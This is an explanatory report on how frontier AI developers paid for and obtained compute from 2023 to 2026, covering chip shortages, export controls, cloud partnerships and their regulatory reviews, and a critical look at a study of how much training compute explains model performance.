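The lowest figure is useful for judging whether GPT-4 could earn back its cost. The $800 million figure is more relevant to a newcomer deciding whether to enter, unless the newcomer can rent the machines from a cloud company. OpenAI rented from Microsoft on private terms, so it probably paid somewhere between the amortised and cloud figures for the final run.

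The estimate for Gemini Ultra, the largest version of Gemini 1.0, is lower, at $30 million, but even less certain. Google trained it on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), which it has never sold, so they have no market price. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of a TPU v4 at about $2,200 and the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip at about $12,100, and used a value in between, about $5,200. With the Nvidia price, the hardware part would be 2.3 times as high. A cloud price would also include a profit margin that Google doesn't pay when it uses its own machines. Staff accounted for 49% of the development cost, an unusually large share, partly because the hardware was cheap and partly because Google listed 941 contributors, against 284 for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues suspect they still overestimated how much many of those people worked on the model.

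The stated error margins put the true amortised cost at 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on Nvidia chips and 0.2 to 5 times for those trained on TPUs. GPT-4's final run may therefore have cost between $12 million and $160 million and Gemini Ultra's between $6 million and $150 million. These ranges are too wide to establish which was more expensive. One of the few checks against a real bill suggests that amortised figures can be too low. Meta's log for OPT-175B, its 2022 imitation of GPT-3, implies a cost of $1.98 million, whereas the cloud method gives $1.5 million and amortisation gives $0.7 million.

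### Research, training runs and serving users

Final training runs were a small part of what a frontier developer spent on compute. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's spending in 2024 from documents that the company had shown to investors:

| Purpose | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | about $4.5 billion | 66% |
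| Inference for users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over. The inference figure leaves out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

By this estimate, OpenAI's research and development compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a ratio between 1.2 and 4, based largely on older models. The two ratios are not strictly comparable because OpenAI's budget also paid for research that would only be useful for later models, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to pay for that research too. The yearly cost F in the break-even calculation should therefore be the whole research budget, which for OpenAI was about $5 billion in compute alone.

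Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers that had published accounts before listing on the stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Developers behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can see what has worked for others, which would raise the share spent on final runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this explanation, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

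### Why money was not enough

For much of 2023, even well-funded developers had to wait for chips. Nvidia controlled about 80% of the AI chip market, according to eNCA's *SK Hynix says high-end AI memory chips almost sold out through 2025*. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced processors, manufactures them.

TSMC could make enough processors for AI chips but could not package them fast enough. Its production lines for that type of processor were running below 70% of capacity because demand for PCs and smartphones was weak, according to the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Nvidia had ordered processors well ahead, and they sat in storage until TSMC could package them. Packaging means mounting the processor and several stacks of very fast memory side by side on a slice of silicon that connects them. Nearly every maker of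 AI chips relied on TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the company could meet about 80% of customers' needs and the shortage would last another year and a half, according to Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*. Other packaging companies were reluctant to invest because one mistake can ruin a package containing a dozen expensive parts.

The fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory, was scarce too. Fortune (2024) reported that by May 2024 SK Hynix, one of Nvidia's main suppliers, had sold all of its output for that year and almost all for 2025.

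The wait for an H100 peaked at 8 to 11 months and had fallen to three or four months by February 2024, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). By then some customers were reselling chips they had hoarded. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's H100 AI GPU shortages ease as lead times drop* reports that later in 2024 the wait fell to 8 to 12 weeks. The shortage was therefore worst in 2023, when developers were trying to match GPT-4, and had eased considerably by the time many of them succeeded.

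The compute shortage lasted longer for the largest buyers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in December 2024 that the company had been short of chips that year but was now short of electrical power instead (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). OpenAI's finance chief similarly claims that more compute would have brought the company customers and revenue faster (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). She points out that revenue and compute both roughly tripled in 2024. That is weak evidence, since revenue also pays for compute, and OpenAI was raising money for data centres.

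When buyers have to queue for chips, whom the seller serves first matters as much as the price. In February 2024, an analyst asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, how the company allocated its chips fairly. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, paid 5–10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies. It says the hyperscalers may also have got new chips earlier, though some smaller cloud companies got early access too.

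### Google's own chips

Google had designed TPUs since the mid-2010s, long before the shortage, and by 2024 it relied on them for most of its computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2024 Google had 916,000 H100-equivalents in TPUs and 433,000 in Nvidia chips. The Decoder's *Google's TPU chips give it the world's largest AI computing power* reports an earlier estimate of at least 600,000 for the TPUs, which was already enough to make Google probably the largest owner of AI compute.

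With TPUs, Google did not have to wait for Nvidia or pay Nvidia's profit margin. Cottier and colleagues estimate that a TPU v4 cost Google less than half the price of an equally fast Nvidia chip. But TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's chips, with the same packaging process and the same kind of memory, as Shilov notes. Google therefore still had to wait for TSMC. It also kept buying Nvidia chips, which many of its cloud customers preferred.

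### Who owned the chips

The research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper chips (the Nvidia generation that includes the H100) each large customer bought in 2024. Oracle's figure comes from Epoch AI, and the rest come from DCD, a data-centre trade publication.

| Buyer | Hopper chips bought in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 |
| ByteDance | about 230,000 |
| Tencent | about 230,000 |
| Meta | 224,000 |
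| xAI and Tesla | about 200,000 |
| Amazon | 196,000 |
| Google | 169,000 |
| Oracle | 125,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the table because they owned almost no chips. Google ranks near the bottom only because the table leaves out TPUs. Meta also ranks too low, since it bought another 173,000 chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, while Microsoft bought 96,000, according to heise's *Microsoft buys most Nvidia accelerators*. The two Chinese companies rank too high because US rules allowed them only weaker versions of the Hopper.

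Omdia's numbers are estimates, and at least one is hard to reconcile with other evidence. In January 2024 Meta announced that it planned to buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year, about 50% more than Omdia estimated it bought. Meta never confirmed whether it met that target. Microsoft's lead seems much more certain, because Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19% of Nvidia's revenue to Microsoft, about twice Meta's share, which is close to the ratio in Omdia's estimates.

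Across all types of chip, the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI, and their share was rising.

### Who used them

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute an LLM developer could use. Google rents chips to outsiders and needs others for search, maps and translation. Meta uses many to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Companies also own chips they have not yet installed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates the total compute that five developers used for research, training and inference. OpenAI's rose from about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later. The table compares the five developers at the end of 2024, with 90% ranges from the accompanying documentation.

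| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2024 | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 214,000–775,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 276,000–485,000 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Meta's AI lab | 248,000 | 124,000–480,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 145,000–298,000 | Press reports of cloud spending |
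| xAI | 203,000 | 171,000–237,000 | Company statements about its data centre |

OpenAI's estimate starts from its disclosure, which Friar repeats, that its computers drew 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment needs about 1,450 watts. If OpenAI filled all of its 2024 expansion with H100s, the sum is

400,000,000 watts ÷ 1,450 watts ≈ 276,000 chips

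Adding the previous year's 103,000 gives 379,000, very close to the published figure. The 2023 figure depends more on which chips OpenAI had. The same 0.2 gigawatts could have powered about 138,000 H100s, or older A100s with the computing power of only about 70,000 H100s, so Epoch AI assumes a mix in line with Nvidia's sales.

Anthropic did not disclose its power use, so its estimate starts from money. Reports put its cloud bill at $2.5 billion in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025, which suggests that by the end of 2024 it was spending at a rate of about $3.6 billion a year. At $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour, that pays for

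$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

The same method gives 506,000 for OpenAI, while power data give 386,000. Epoch AI prefers the lower figure because it requires fewer assumptions, but the difference is a fair indication of how uncertain the Anthropic estimate is.

To estimate DeepMind's compute, Epoch AI started from the 1.36 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assumed that 71% of them were running, and assigned 44% of those to DeepMind. It calls its range for DeepMind's share "a fairly unprincipled guess". The calculation for Meta is similar but has firmer evidence in one respect, because Meta had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training its frontier models by late 2024. xAI's compute is the easiest to estimate. The company had 100,000 chips running at its Colossus site in Memphis by September 2024, was installing another 100,000 at the end of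 the year, and rented some more.

The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more compute. Anthropic very probably had less than OpenAI. The estimate excludes some chips on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter.

DeepMind and Meta's lab each used only about 30% of the chips their parent companies owned. OpenAI owned hardly any chips but could use roughly as many as DeepMind. A developer could therefore have frontier-scale compute in 2024 without owning data centres, as long as an owner would rent them out. LLM developers also did not use most of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10–15% at the end of 2025 and lower a year earlier.

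### Export controls and Chinese developers

Chinese developers could not freely buy Nvidia's best AI chips because the US government restricted their export to China in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that China had probably bought 10–20% of all A100s until then. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions that complied with the rules. An H800 has the same peak computing speed as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This matters most in training, where chips already spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. Denain and Wu therefore assume that developers get less computation from an H800 than from an H100.

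The US tightened its rules on chip exports to China in late 2023, and Nvidia brought out the H20, which had much less processing power than the H800. Chinese companies could keep using the H800s they already had, buy H20s, or turn to Huawei's Ascend chips. They could also legally rent the best American chips in data centres outside China.

Some chips reached China illegally. Epoch AI cites a 2025 estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought in over 100,000 A100s and H100s in 2024. Epoch itself estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled in across 2024 and 2025. It puts all of China's official purchases from Nvidia since 2022 at about 400,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Google DeepMind alone was using at the end of 2024. If these figures are approximately right, smuggled chips may have added more computing power than legal ones over those two years.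 The number of chips is a poor guide to computing power here, since Omdia estimates that ByteDance and Tencent together bought some 460,000 Hoppers in 2024, which is more than Epoch's H100-equivalent total for all official purchases since 2022.

Money as well as export controls limited the smaller Chinese developers. Over roughly comparable twelve-month periods, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute and Z.ai $216 million, according to Denain and Wu, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion. Even with unrestricted access to H100s, neither start-up could have bought compute on OpenAI's scale with those budgets. ByteDance and Tencent could afford far more chips, so the controls probably held them back more than the start-ups.

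## How did developers without their own data centres get compute?

At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic together were using roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents, nearly all of them in other companies' data centres. They got this compute mainly through partnerships with cloud companies that were also their investors and, in part, their competitors. xAI built its own data centre instead. The founders of three other start-ups, Inflection AI, Adept and Character.AI, went to work for the cloud companies.

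Most of the detail about the partnerships comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over internal documents. Most company names are blacked out in the published version, so it is often unclear which partnership a finding concerns.

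### How the exchange works

The deals followed a common pattern:

1. A cloud company buys shares in a developer, or lends it money that can later turn into shares.
2. The developer promises to spend a set amount on that company's cloud, often a large part of what it has just received.
3. The cloud company supplies chips at a discount and counts the payments as revenue.
4. It also gets a share of the developer's revenue, the right to offer the developer's models to its own customers and, in some deals, exclusivity.

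The FTC calls this circular spending. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, which spends $800 million of it on the company's cloud, and that the service costs $500 million to provide. The cloud company makes $300 million on the service. If its chips would otherwise have stood idle, it has in effect paid $700 million for shares priced at $1 billion. During the shortage of 2023, however, the cloud company could probably have rented the chips to someone else for the same $800 million, in which case the shares cost it the full $1 billion.

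The arrangement also limited the cloud companies' risk. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the capacity or use it itself. Another listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. The FTC's staff concluded from the documents that several companies may have seen the investment and the cloud contract as linked, although at least one cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams handled them.

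The main benefit of a cloud partnership for the developer was priority access to computing power. One AI developer told reporters in 2023 that it was impossible to get AI servers from the big cloud providers without an existing contract or payment in advance. Partners also got discounts, some much larger than certain advertised ones. The FTC did not study what other large customers had negotiated privately, so it could not tell whether partners got better prices than those customers.

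### The terms of the three deals

The FTC collected the investment and spending figures below from public sources. The other terms come from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which reviewed the same partnerships.

| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invested or promised by the end of 2024 | $13.75 billion | $8 billion | up to $2.55 billion |
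| Cloud spending the developer promised | "billions" | at least $4 billion | at least $3 billion |
| Supply of compute | Microsoft only | Amazon first, others allowed | Not exclusive |
| Investor's rights to the models | Exclusive licence, with exceptions | Non-exclusive | Non-exclusive |
| Formal influence | No board seat; an observer from December 2023 to July 2024 | Right to be consulted, no votes | Right to be consulted, no votes |

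Microsoft's deal with OpenAI was the oldest and the most restrictive. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, an undisclosed sum in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Microsoft built supercomputers on which OpenAI had to buy capacity, and was the sole supplier of OpenAI's other compute. Only OpenAI and Microsoft could commercialise OpenAI's technology. The main exception to Microsoft's rights was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined future AI that would match people at most kinds of work.

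Microsoft and OpenAI shared revenue with each other. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. If that rate applied to all of OpenAI's roughly $3.5 billion in 2024 revenue, OpenAI owed Microsoft about $700 million. Microsoft paid OpenAI a share of what it earned from OpenAI's models. The FTC confirmed that several of the partnerships included revenue sharing but redacted the rates. It cited press reports that the cloud companies also received a share of sales through the developers' own APIs, so they earned money from customers who didn't use their clouds.

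Anthropic's two deals left it freer to choose its cloud providers. Amazon invested $1.25 billion in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, according to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024). Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024. Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, use Amazon's own chips and help design the next ones. It was still allowed to buy compute from Google, and it did so.

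### What the investors learned, and what leaving would cost

All three cloud companies were developing LLMs of their own, and the partnerships let them observe a competitor closely. The FTC found that at least one could see how many customers its partner's own API had and the weekly changes in its revenue. At least one contract required the developer to provide financial and performance data. One cloud company called its partnership a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure. Another planned to train its models on its partner's outputs, and at least one saw the partnership as a stopgap until its own model was competitive. Some partners also exchanged engineers, which one company described as the main way of transferring technology.

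Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that Microsoft had the rights, people, compute and data to continue alone if OpenAI disappeared. He was probably too optimistic. A year later, neither Microsoft nor Amazon had a model of its own among the Arena's leaders, so access to a partner's technology was not enough to catch up quickly.

Developers would have found it hard to switch clouds. A developer that had promised to spend billions on one cloud had less to spend on another. Switching was also technically difficult, because software written for Amazon's chips does not run on Nvidia's, and Amazon and Google each offered their chips only in their own clouds. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

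Two FTC commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, objected to the part of the report on switching costs and other possible effects on competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which Holyoak joined, Ferguson (2025) called that part speculation from a quick study of only three partnerships and told readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He became the FTC's chairman three days later. The objection is fair when applied to the report's predictions, and the staff themselves wrote that they had not analysed the effect on competition. But both commissioners voted to publish the report, and Ferguson said that it added valuable insights from the companies' documents.

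### Building a data centre: xAI

xAI also started by renting. Musk said in July 2024 that the company had trained Grok-2 on 24,000 H100s rented from Oracle. The model that took xAI to third place in the Arena therefore did not depend on a data centre of its own.

xAI raised $6 billion in May 2024 and turned a disused Electrolux factory in Memphis into the Colossus data centre. The first 100,000 chips were running by September, after 122 days by the company's account. The local grid could not yet supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost $2.5–3 billion, or up to half of what the company had just raised. In December it raised another $6 billion.

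Musk said xAI built its own data centre because it had to move faster than its competitors to catch up. Building also meant that xAI did not have to give a cloud company a share of its revenue or let one see its accounts. It was still not completely independent of its suppliers, because Nvidia invested in its December funding round. Few other founders could have raised $12 billion in a year for a company with so little revenue, so hardly any other developer could do the same.

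### Leaving the race: Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, raised $1.3 billion in 2023 at a valuation of $4 billion, according to *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection*. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 employees. Microsoft paid $650 million, of which $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for a promise not to sue over the hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. Microsoft said the payment would compensate Inflection's investors and prevent lawsuits over trade secrets, and denied choosing this structure to avoid a merger review, according to Fortune (2024).

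Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that some investors would get back 1.5 times their money. At that rate, $650 million would repay only about $430 million of investment, a third of what Inflection had raised the year before, so investors must have received different terms unless money also came from elsewhere.

Suleyman told Fortune that he wanted to create "incredible products" for consumers at Microsoft. Inflection's problem was probably the lack of a business that could pay for its chips, rather than a shortage of chips. Verdict reported that after the deal, Inflection was trying to get rid of some of its computing power.

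Adept, which was building AI agents for office work, raised $350 million in March 2023. In June 2024 its chief executive, David Luan, and four other co-founders moved to Amazon, which also licensed some of Adept's technology for an undisclosed fee. Adept said that continuing with its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models such as LLMs (AWSInsider, 2024). It decided to concentrate on agents instead.

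Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate real and fictional people, made its deal with Google in August 2024. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion, and the start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google. Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, became one of Gemini's three leaders. Character.AI said it would now use outside LLMs as well as its own, which would free resources to adapt models and build new products, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*.

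Adept and Character.AI both cited the cost of developing models. They had just lost their founders and so had a motive to present the change as a sensible choice, but the explanation is consistent with reported costs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in April 2024 that models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, nearly three times what Adept had raised in its largest round.

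### Did the partnerships control rivals or create them?

Critics of the partnerships worry about both the partners and other companies that need chips. A cloud company that owns part of one developer has a reason to keep chips from that developer's competitors. The FTC found that in 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips. This could be a sign of foreclosure, but any seller in a shortage would also prefer customers who sign long contracts.

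The evidence that an investor could restrict its own partner is stronger, at least for Microsoft. According to the CMA, Microsoft's hold over compute affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. In early 2023 OpenAI discussed with Microsoft a plan to work with a company whose software competed with Microsoft's, and the plan did not go ahead. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it, but in September 2024 it changed its position and gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI was renegotiating its compute contracts around that time, so it had an interest in complaining, but the CMA also relied on Microsoft's own documents.

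OpenAI did not always do what Microsoft wanted. In August 2023 it launched a version of ChatGPT for large companies, which competed directly for Microsoft's customers, and it later made a deal with Apple.

The opposite view is that there would have been fewer rivals to control without the cloud companies. According to the FTC, the cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and compute for both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had no large platform or advertising income, yet its models competed directly with those of Google, one of its investors. If it had relied on ordinary venture capital, it might well have ended like Adept. Mistral stayed close to the frontier with much less money from a cloud company (Microsoft invested only $16 million), but did not reach the top.

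CCIA (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, defended the Amazon deal by noting that the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors in foundation models. Only 16 developers had surpassed even the original GPT-4 by November 2024, so the CMA's count is not very informative about the frontier.

The two views are compatible, since an investor can make a company possible and then restrict it. Its power to do so depends largely on whether the company has another supplier of compute. Anthropic could move work between Amazon and Google, while OpenAI had to ask Microsoft before moving work elsewhere.

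### What the UK authority decided

In early 2024 the CMA warned of an "interconnected web" of more than 90 partnerships and investments among a few large technology companies and AI developers, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*. It reviewed five deals between December 2023 and March 2025. Under the rules in force in 2024, it could act only if one company gained at least "material influence" over another's policy, and either the target's UK turnover was above £70 million or the two companies had a combined UK share of at least 25% in some product or service. If a deal met these conditions, the CMA then considered whether it harmed competition.

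| Deal | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024, no power to review | Agreements too small to make Mistral dependent |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024, a merger, but allowed | Inflection had little business in the UK |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024, no power to review | Turnover and market share too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024, no power to review | No material influence |
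| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025, no power to review | High influence since 2019, but not control |

The CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. According to the law firm Bird & Bird, the CMA reasoned that Microsoft had acquired the team's "collective know-how", which might be enough by itself to count as a business.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, because the deal did not meet the size tests. It did examine Google's influence, and its *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no votes or board seat, that other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and that Anthropic seemed to have arranged its supply to avoid depending on one company. Google and Anthropic were in frequent contact, but mostly about technical matters.

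The OpenAI case took much longer. It began in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and Microsoft had offered jobs to him and the whole staff. Altman returned as chief executive within days. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but not driven them, and had less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. By then it was too late to review the influence Microsoft had gained in 2019, so the deal could qualify for review only if that influence had since grown into control. The CMA decided that it had not, giving particular weight to changes in January 2025 that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for compute. Critics suspected that government pressure to prioritise economic growth had affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*.

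Of the five decisions, only the one on Inflection assessed harm to competition. The other four are therefore not evidence that the partnerships were harmless, and the CMA said so about its OpenAI decision.

### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

Under the January 2025 terms, OpenAI could buy new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft chose not to provide it, although Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API. Microsoft also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. This allowed OpenAI to form Stargate, a joint venture with SoftBank, Oracle and the investment company MGX that planned to spend an initial $100 billion on data centres. In 2025 OpenAI also signed contracts with the cloud companies CoreWeave, Oracle, Google and Amazon.

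In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft would keep exclusive access to OpenAI's models until OpenAI achieved AGI, according to *Microsoft And OpenAI Has Amended Their Long Term Agreement* (Ranasinghe, 2026). OpenAI used the same exchange of investment for cloud spending to secure Amazon as a second supplier. Under their deal of February 2026, Index.vn reports, Amazon may put as much as $50 billion into OpenAI, while OpenAI added $100 billion of spending over eight years to an earlier $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud.

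Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. Microsoft kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

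Microsoft could not keep OpenAI dependent on it permanently, but it could delay OpenAI's independence, and it was well paid for giving up its rights. Microsoft's exclusivity was in force throughout 2023 and 2024, and OpenAI gained full freedom to sell through other clouds only in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI was in an unusually strong position to negotiate, with the best-known product in the industry and other investors eager to replace Microsoft's money. A smaller developer with a single supplier might not have got the same terms. Scrutiny by the authorities may also have helped. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while the CMA and the FTC were both investigating, and it relaxed its control over OpenAI's compute six weeks before the CMA's decision.

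## Did more compute put a developer ahead?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI went to great trouble to get chips because they expected more compute to give them better models. The evidence from 2023 and 2024 supports this where the difference in compute was large, say tenfold or more. The differences among the leading developers were much smaller and explain little of how they ranked.

### Scaling laws and the compute formula

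In its simplest form, the scaling law for a model's error is

error = A × C^(−b)

where C is the training compute, and A and b are constants that researchers measure on small models. With b = 0.05, a realistic value for the error in predicting text, ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11%, and twice as much lowers it by about 3%. If two developers use the same methods, the one with half the compute will always be slightly behind.

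But A and b describe one training recipe. A developer with better data or a better design has a lower A and reaches the same error with less compute. Whether compute decides the ranking therefore depends on how much developers differ in their recipes compared with how much they differ in compute.

The rule of thumb for training compute can be written as

C = 6 × parameters × tokens

Of the six operations, about two go into making a prediction and four into working out how to adjust the parameters. Take DBRX, an open-weight model that the software company Databricks released in March 2024. It has 132 billion parameters, and Databricks trained it on 12 trillion tokens, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). DBRX is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, in this case 36 billion. Its training compute was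 therefore about

6 × (36 × 10⁹) × (12 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations

Anyone who used all 132 billion parameters in the formula would get 9.5 × 10²⁴, nearly four times too much.

### A test on 809 models

The largest test of how much scale matters comes from Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They adjusted the scores so that pure guessing earns zero, and then estimated this equation:

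ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the adjusted score. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a right answer, which allows for the fact that each extra point is harder to gain near 100%. The terms on the right have the following meanings:

- **β × log₁₀(C)** is the effect of scale. β is 0.789, so ten times as much compute multiplies the odds by about 2.2. A model scoring 50% would rise to 69%.
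- **Period** is progress that the whole field shared. It captures how much better models became from one period to the next with the same compute.
- **Developer** is a company's own "secret sauce", its average advantage over small developers with the same compute.
- **Model** is whatever remains, such as a specialised purpose or an unusually successful training run.

Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

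compute multiplier = 10^(effect ÷ β)

The period effect for July 2024 to March 2025 is 0.692 relative to the first period, which ended in September 2023. A developer in the first period would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score (10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) ≈ 7.5). All of this gain had appeared by the first half of 2024, when the effect was 0.702.

| Difference | Size in compute |
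|---|---|
| Training compute of the top model, last period against first | about 5,000-fold |
| Training compute, 95th against 5th percentile of all models | 1,321-fold |
| Shared progress, last period against first | 7.5-fold |
| Efficiency of the best developer against small developers | 61-fold |
| Efficiency of models from the same developer, 90th against 10th percentile | 41-fold |

Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer's identity explains 14%, and another 47% is specific to the individual model.

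Compute looks far more important at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compare the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to scale, which they summarise as 80–90%. These shares are hard to interpret because a logarithmic scale has no natural zero from which to count compute. The change between the two models is clearer. The log-odds rose by 2.5. By their estimates, compute added 2.9, more than the whole improvement, while shared progress added 0.7, the developer added 0.3 and the model term subtracted 1.3. They conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute.

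### Problems with the frontier result

The frontier result depends heavily on two models, and neither is a good choice. Llama 2 70B came out four months after GPT-4, which was a better model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 26 times as many as Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Starting from Llama 2 makes the growth in frontier compute look much larger than it was.

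OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used an estimate from *Models Table*, a list on LifeArchitect.ai that puts the model at 5.4 trillion parameters. Their figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations implies that OpenAI trained it on some 120 trillion tokens, eight times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI's ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and 90 to 165 days imply a much lower total, between 1 and 5 × 10²⁶ operations if the chips ran at 35% of their peak speed. Even 100,000 H100s running at full speed for 165 days would have performed only about a third of the operations in the study's figure.

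The result depends heavily on which compute figures are used. If GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and GPT-4.5 took 3 × 10²⁶, frontier compute grew about 14-fold instead of 5,000-fold. With the study's β, that growth accounts for 0.9 in log-odds, not much more than the 0.7 from shared progress.

Because the estimates for closed models were uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that relied on *Models Table*. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model, with 73.2%. Compute still appears to account for 1.5 of the 1.8 rise in log-odds. (Their table gives the total as 2.5, which doesn't match the scores.) But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, 10^25.8, matches the formula only if all 671 billion of its parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion per token, so the true figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, only four times Llama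 2 70B's. Compute would then account for less than 0.5, or about a quarter of the improvement. The same error may explain why DeepSeek appears to be the least efficient major developer, at only 2.3 times the efficiency of small ones.

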